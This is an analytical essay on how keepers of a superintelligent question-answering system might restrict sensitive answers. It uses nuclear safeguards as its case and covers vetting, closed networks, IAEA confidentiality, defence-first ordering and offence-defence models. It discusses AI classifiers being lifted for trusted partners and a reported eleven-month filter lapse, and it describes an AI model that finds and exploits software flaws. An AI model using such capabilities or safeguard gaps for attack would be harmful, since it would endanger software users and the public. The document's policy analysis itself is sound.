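If one asker in a thousand is an evader, refusing everyone is the better choice only if answering an evader does at least 999 times as much harm as answering an honest person does good. That harm, H, includes only what the answer adds. Miller published his estimate for large reprocessing plants in 1990, so a chatbot that repeats it adds almost no harm. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 evaluations use a similar standard, comparing what a model makes possible with what people could do with 2023 tools.

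A superintelligent system would be valuable mainly for answers that nobody had published. Both B and H could be large for those answers, and the keepers would have little evidence about either. Today's classifiers mostly deal with questions whose answers are already in libraries or already secret, so the keepers could learn little about new answers even from a very good record on those questions. The decision is easiest where a method works just as well after it is published, as with the simple yearly total in plutonium accounting.

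### Vetted users, general answers and closed networks

The keepers could answer sensitive questions only for people they had checked. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan to vet partners who needed looser filters, based on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Anthropic says some users can now use models without the classifiers that restrict output. The *Claude Fable 5 System Card* describes one model that Anthropic released in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners.

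Vetting takes staff and time, and it excludes students and independent researchers, who have found many of the flaws in verification methods. Exemptions also have to be tracked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from these chats for eleven months. The company disclosed the lapse itself, but it lasted a long time for a system meant to act within seconds.

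Vetting has a more basic weakness in safeguards, where the suspected violator is usually a government. Every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must keep its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The officials who run it have excellent credentials and need to understand detection limits. If their government decided to divert plutonium, it might order them to hide the loss. A background check is good at excluding thieves and terrorists, but it can't predict what a government will decide in five years.

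Another option is to answer everyone in general terms. OpenAI trains its newer models to give "safe completions", which means judging whether the answer is safe instead of guessing what the user intends. A model might explain why measurement errors limit plutonium accounting without calculating the limit for a particular plant. This suits students, but an inspector already knows the principle and needs the figure. General answers also provide less protection than they seem to, because some are formulas. For example, the formula for the smallest detectable loss requires only the standard deviation of a plant's material unaccounted for. The operator knows that number better than anyone else, so he can use the formula to calculate the smallest detectable loss at his own plant.

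The keepers could also deliver answers only to an institution, over a closed network. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for American national security work, is provided in a similar way. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report says that Claude Gov refuses fewer national security requests than the ordinary models. Its users all have at least a Secret clearance and work on accredited networks, but Anthropic doesn't monitor what they do with it. In effect, the company relies on the government's controls instead of its own. This is reasonable if the government is trustworthy, but outsiders have no way to find out if it isn't.

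The IAEA would be the natural recipient for safeguards. A closed system could help its analysts interpret satellite images and trade records without revealing what had caught their attention. It would be less useful for new instruments, because inspectors can't normally install equipment in a plant without telling the state what it is, and that state's experts will want to study it. Other governments would also wonder what an American company had built into a system that only the IAEA could examine. A secret method couldn't benefit from public criticism or act as a deterrent.

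### What the IAEA publishes and what it keeps confidential

The IAEA has for decades chosen which knowledge of this kind to publish and which to withhold. It publishes its significant quantities, its timeliness goals, and target values for the accuracy of common measurement methods, and it explains how seals and environmental samples work. A state can therefore work out roughly how large a loss of nuclear material the agency hopes to detect, and how soon.

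The standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to keep what it learns in a state confidential, including information about particular plants, with limited exceptions. The agency may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it for their work. It may also publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Governments insisted on these rules partly to protect commercial secrets, and many would probably let inspectors see less without them.

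Similarly, under the agreement, the IAEA tells a state the general periods in which to expect inspectors, but may carry out some randomly selected routine inspections without notice.

A question-answering system could follow the same pattern by explaining methods to everyone and restricting answers about named plants, inspection dates or the blind spots of a particular instrument. This would be easier to enforce than a rule based on intentions, because a classifier can often recognise a named plant in the text. Answers to some general questions would still help evaders, so the problem of identical content would remain, but there would be fewer difficult questions.

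The IAEA's confidentiality is imperfect. Its reports on Iran go to member states and often reach journalists the same day, which is how the public learned the size of Iran's uranium stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. That leak probably did more good than harm, but it shows how hard it is to restrict an answer once a board of 35 governments is entitled to read it.

### Information that is secret from the start

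In the United States, a government document normally becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, requires no such decision for a category called Restricted Data. This category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists.

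A person needs both a clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data. Anthropic's 2024 criteria for vetting partners were similar, but the Atomic Energy Act provides for prison sentences, while a company can only close an account.

The government has occasionally applied the rule to people who never worked for it. In 1979 it persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources and interviews. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a laser enrichment method that an Australian company had developed privately.

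The definition depends on the subject of the information, not on who produced it. Read literally, it would cover an answer that an AI system had worked out from public facts, although no court seems to have ruled on this. Most answers about detectors would fall outside it. An answer about how small a hidden enrichment plant could be might fall within it, even if an inspector asked for purely defensive reasons, because a good answer would probably describe a better way to enrich uranium. American keepers would need cleared staff and a secure network before asking such a question, since the answer could be classified as soon as it appeared.

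## Whether answering defensive questions first shifts the balance

The people who control a superintelligent question-answering system could choose for a while which answers came first, though they couldn't prevent every dangerous answer from eventually becoming known. Whether that choice would matter depends mostly on how long people take to turn an answer into working equipment, and on what happens to a state that gets caught.

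### The case for choosing the order

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, whatever the law says. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, the idea behind defence-first ordering. His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build offensive versions.

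Bostrom limited his claim about bans to technologies that need no rare materials or large plants. Nuclear weapons need both, so a ban on them is easier to enforce and the argument for answering defensive questions first is less urgent. This would not hold if a question-answering system could show how to build small, cheap plants.

The idea may have an ancient precedent. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points to the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare, in the hope of making aggression impractical.

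*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns Bostrom's idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It advises them to delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and favour those that reduce it. The risk-reducing technologies may be defensive technologies, safety technologies or substitutes. A substitute replaces the technology that causes the harm, as low-emission energy does. In the nuclear case, a seismic station is defensive, a reactor core adjusted to make less plutonium is a safety technology, and low-enriched fuel is a substitute for highly enriched uranium.

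To use the policy, someone has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, as did the later journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Keepers would have unusual control over timing because they could choose not to ask a question. RAND's discovery of decoupling during its work on test detection suggests that foresight would be harder.

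### Telling a defensive answer from an offensive one

People can put defence first only if they can recognise it. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined whether they can in his 1978 work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. He thought the severity of the dilemma depended on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and on whether defensive weapons differed from offensive ones. If they differ, peaceful states can arm without alarming each other, and a state that plans to attack reveals its plans by the weapons it buys.

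Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought it hopeless to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, because the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis was less pessimistic and considered forts close to purely defensive, since they can keep an enemy out but can't occupy territory. But even forts can support aggression. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister expected that fortifying the western border would make Central European countries rethink their foreign policies, because France could no longer enter Germany.

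Jervis's mobility test also works fairly well for detectors. An instrument fixed beside a reactor with the owner's permission resembles a fort, because it reveals nothing about any other place. A method that can find buildings or submarines anywhere without permission is more like mobile artillery.

The word "balance" can hide this difference. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people use the word for the temptation to attack, the damage done, the difficulty of an attack and several other things. The paper recommends pushing the balance towards defence without worrying too much about which side is ahead. That is sensible advice for software, but it may not suit nuclear technology, because a method for finding hidden nuclear plants could make both a covert programme harder and a bombing raid easier.

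A defensive answer may also reveal science that attackers can use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence, such as tools that find software flaws, may also speed up offence. Similarly, a better way to measure enrichment would help inspectors check a declared plant, but it could also help operators run a secret one. Keepers could reduce this risk by first asking for answers that need little new science, such as a design for a cheaper light sensor.

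*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) offers a way to judge individual answers by whether the knowledge in them helps attackers or defenders more. It cites a legal scholar, Swire, who compared software with military secrets. Publishing code tends to help defenders, because its flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of one can fix it. Armies don't publish maps of their landmines, because outsiders can teach them little about where to put them. By this reasoning, disclosing a weakness in a detector would tend to help defenders if engineers could correct it in a month, but attackers if the correction would take ten years.

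### When growth on both sides helps the attacker

An answerer, or several rival ones, might make attackers and defenders more capable together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. One of their two main examples is the "zero day", a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to know

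S = A × (N − D) ÷ N

flaws that the defender has missed. The table uses their example of a system with ten flaws. Its last column, which isn't in their paper, gives the defender a lead of three.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Missed by a defender who finds as many | Missed by a defender who finds three more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

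In this model, if both sides put in equal effort, the average number of flaws that only the attacker has found rises until each side has found half of them, then falls to zero when none are left. It rises at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, and falls later because the defender has found nearly all of them. If the defender starts three flaws ahead, the peak drops from 2.5 flaws to about 1.2, so going first roughly halves the greatest danger but doesn't remove it.

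Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the eventual swing to defence:

- the defender can hold any point that it fully covers;
- with enough investment, it can fully cover every point;
- before then, the attacker can find gaps;
- the whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but one gap is enough for some success.

For nuclear weapons, each possible source of a bomb's worth of fissile material could count as a point. The last two conditions clearly hold. The first holds at an ordinary reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but not at a large reprocessing plant, where losing 8 kg of plutonium barely changes the chance of an alarm. The second is doubtful because a state can put a hidden plant somewhere new, and inspectors can't look everywhere. Defence could still win in the end, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but there is no good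 reason to assume it will.

The model also assumes defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect their computer security, and it applies equally to an inspectorate with a strained budget. If the IAEA couldn't afford to install the methods an answerer gave it, only the attackers would become more capable.

Even a shift towards defence might not help at first. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because staying safe takes a lot of weapons and any wars are large. A shift that began from a very large offensive advantage could therefore leave them worse off. But the model covers open war, so it applies more to missile defence and submarines than to inspections.

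### How long the head start lasts

A defensive answer protects nobody until people have built and installed something. If L is the delay before a weapon builder can get the matching offensive answer, and T is the time needed to deploy the defence, then

protected period = L − T

Suppose, for illustration, that the IAEA's analysts need six months to test and install a new tool for sorting satellite images, while new instruments for plants around the world take ten years to license, fund and install.

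| Delay before the offensive answer (L) | Defence takes six months | Defence takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | −9 years |
| 3 years | 2½ years | −7 years |
| 15 years | 14½ years | 5 years |

A negative figure is the time between weapon builders getting their answer and inspectors getting their equipment. Answering the defensive question first still shortens that gap, provided that the answer doesn't help attackers. In the second row, the gap is seven years, but it would have been ten if both answers had come out on the same day.

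Waiting for political consent can make T much longer than any engineering schedule. Eleven states were still using the old small quantities protocol twenty years after the IAEA's board authorised the new one. Where a government refuses access altogether, as Iran has, T has no known end.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because an attacker also needs time to build. If the offensive answer describes an enrichment plant that takes four years to build, the inspectors' seven-year gap shrinks to three.

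Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten the dangerous interval between a new weapon and the defence against it by speeding up research. But that depends on research being the slow part. For example, scientists without an answerer might need eight years to invent a detector and ten more to install it, while weapon builders might need fifteen years to find their own answer. The defence would then arrive three years after the offensive answer. If an answerer supplied the detector design immediately and a rival system supplied the offensive answer after three years, installing the detector would still take ten years. The gap would grow to seven years, because the defence would arrive eight years earlier and the offensive answer twelve years earlier.

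The keepers control L only while nobody else has a comparable system. If they planned to withhold an answer for twenty years and a rival released it after three, L would be three. The model of races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is somewhat reassuring. In it, a lagging state doesn't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. Bitter rivalries are more dangerous, and states in them are the most likely to want a secret weapon.

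A better system also does not guarantee a better defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker model.

Rivals might do less damage if their systems tended to give the same answers as the defender's. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favour the defender. If two systems would find the same weaknesses in a detector, keepers who asked first and fixed those weaknesses would have fixed most of what a rival could discover. It is a guess that superintelligent systems would overlap this much.

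### When better detection deters

Detection can also work by persuading a government not to start. Suppose a state expects to gain g from a covert programme, inspectors detect the programme with probability p, and detection brings a penalty F. The state starts only if

g > p × F

The table sets the gain at 10 and raises the chance of detection from 50 to 90 per cent.

| Penalty if detected | Expected penalty at 50% | Expected penalty at 90% | What the state does |
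|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 7.2 | Starts in both cases |
| 15 | 7.5 | 13.5 | Starts at 50%, but not at 90% |
| 30 | 15 | 27 | Doesn't start in either case |

The better detector changes the decision only if the penalty is between about 11 and 20. Above that range, the state was already unwilling to take the risk. If the penalty is less than 10, even guaranteed detection won't deter it.

Other governments may also fail to impose the penalty. When enforcement is unlikely, diplomats could achieve more by making it likelier than physicists could by improving detection. Suppose the penalty is 30 but the state sees only a one-in-four chance that anyone will enforce it. The expected penalty is then 3.75 at 50 per cent detection and 6.75 at 90 per cent, so the state starts either way. If the chance of enforcement rose to three in four, the expected penalty would be 11.25 even with the old detector,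 which is enough to deter the state.

The simple formula assumes that a state keeps its gain even if inspectors detect the programme. North Korea roughly fits this description, since inspectors found its declaration false in 1992 and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If detection always came early enough to stop the programme, the state would gain only when it escaped detection, and it would start only if

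(1 − p) × g > p × F

At 50 per cent detection, deterring the state would then take a penalty above 10, but at 90 per cent a penalty of just over 1 would be enough. Better detection is therefore worth much more if someone can act on it in time. This gives an answerer's keepers a reason to prefer methods that provide an early warning over methods that provide a very certain warning late.

A state can also switch to another route to a bomb. Garfinkel and Dafoe recall that France fortified only part of its eastern border before the Second World War, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked where the Maginot Line didn't reach. Similarly, a state facing better reactor monitoring might enrich uranium instead.

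But switching usually leaves the state worse off. Suppose the penalty is 15, the plutonium route is worth 10 with a 50 per cent chance of detection, and the enrichment route is worth 7 with a 40 per cent chance. Under the first formula, the state expects a profit of 2.5 from plutonium and 1 from enrichment, so it chooses plutonium. If inspectors raise detection on that route to 90 per cent, the state switches to enrichment and its expected profit falls by more than half. Raising detection of enrichment from 40 to 47 per cent would then be enough to deter it. Without the better reactor monitoring, that increase would have made no difference, because the state would still have chosen plutonium. Keepers should probably ask about both routes, and work hardest on whichever one a state would choose next.

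False confidence is harder to put into the formula, because the state decides according to the detection probability it believes in. If a method has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation but is believed to have a 90 per cent chance, that belief may deter violators until someone tests it. But it may also mislead the inspectorate, which might make fewer visits or stop maintaining older methods. People could easily trust an answer from a superintelligent system more than its test results justify. The obvious remedy is to have an independent team try to defeat each new method before anyone gives up an old one. This takes time, which adds to T, and keepers in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

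### The 2026 head start for software defenders

The closest thing to a real trial of defence-first ordering is in computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company let defenders use the model before any general release because it expected other companies to develop similar models soon.

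Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also describes a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were both real and serious.

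Repairing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects, and the projects had fixed 75. The average repair took two weeks. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did much better. Using another Claude model, they fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

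The open-source backlog has since grown. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's running total for 22 May, which covered flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
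| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and the projects fixed about 23. At that rate of repair, clearing the existing backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The actual rate is probably somewhat higher, because the company thinks it misses some repairs that projects don't announce.

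*About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw privately and gives them time to repair it before publishing the details. The industry usually allows 90 days. This protects users while the maintainers work, but if they miss the deadline, the flaw may be published before a repair is ready. Users also have to install the repair, so a fixed flaw can remain exploitable for some time.

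The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked people to trust figures they couldn't check. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers already had much of the offensive answer in April, and defenders had little or no head start. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

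The evidence so far shows that early access helped organisations that could repair their own software quickly, but it mostly gave the volunteers a longer list of work. Nobody has shown how many attacks early access prevented. Measuring that would require comparing these organisations with similar ones that did not have access.

An attacker can use a software flaw within hours of learning about it, but someone with a design for an enrichment plant still has to build the plant, which would give nuclear defenders more time. They also have fewer places to protect, with roughly 1,400 declared sites.

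The bigger difference is whether the owner consents to the defence, and it favours the attacker. The owner of flawed software nearly always wants to repair it, even if doing so takes months. A nuclear plant may belong to the government that inspectors are worried about, and that government can refuse the new instrument. A detector also protects only while someone maintains it and the state allows it to stay, whereas a software repair is permanent once users have installed it.

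Results would also be harder to measure. Anthropic can count repairs, though incompletely. But a government that considered building a secret plant and decided against it would probably not tell anyone, so the keepers might never learn whether answering defensive questions first had worked.
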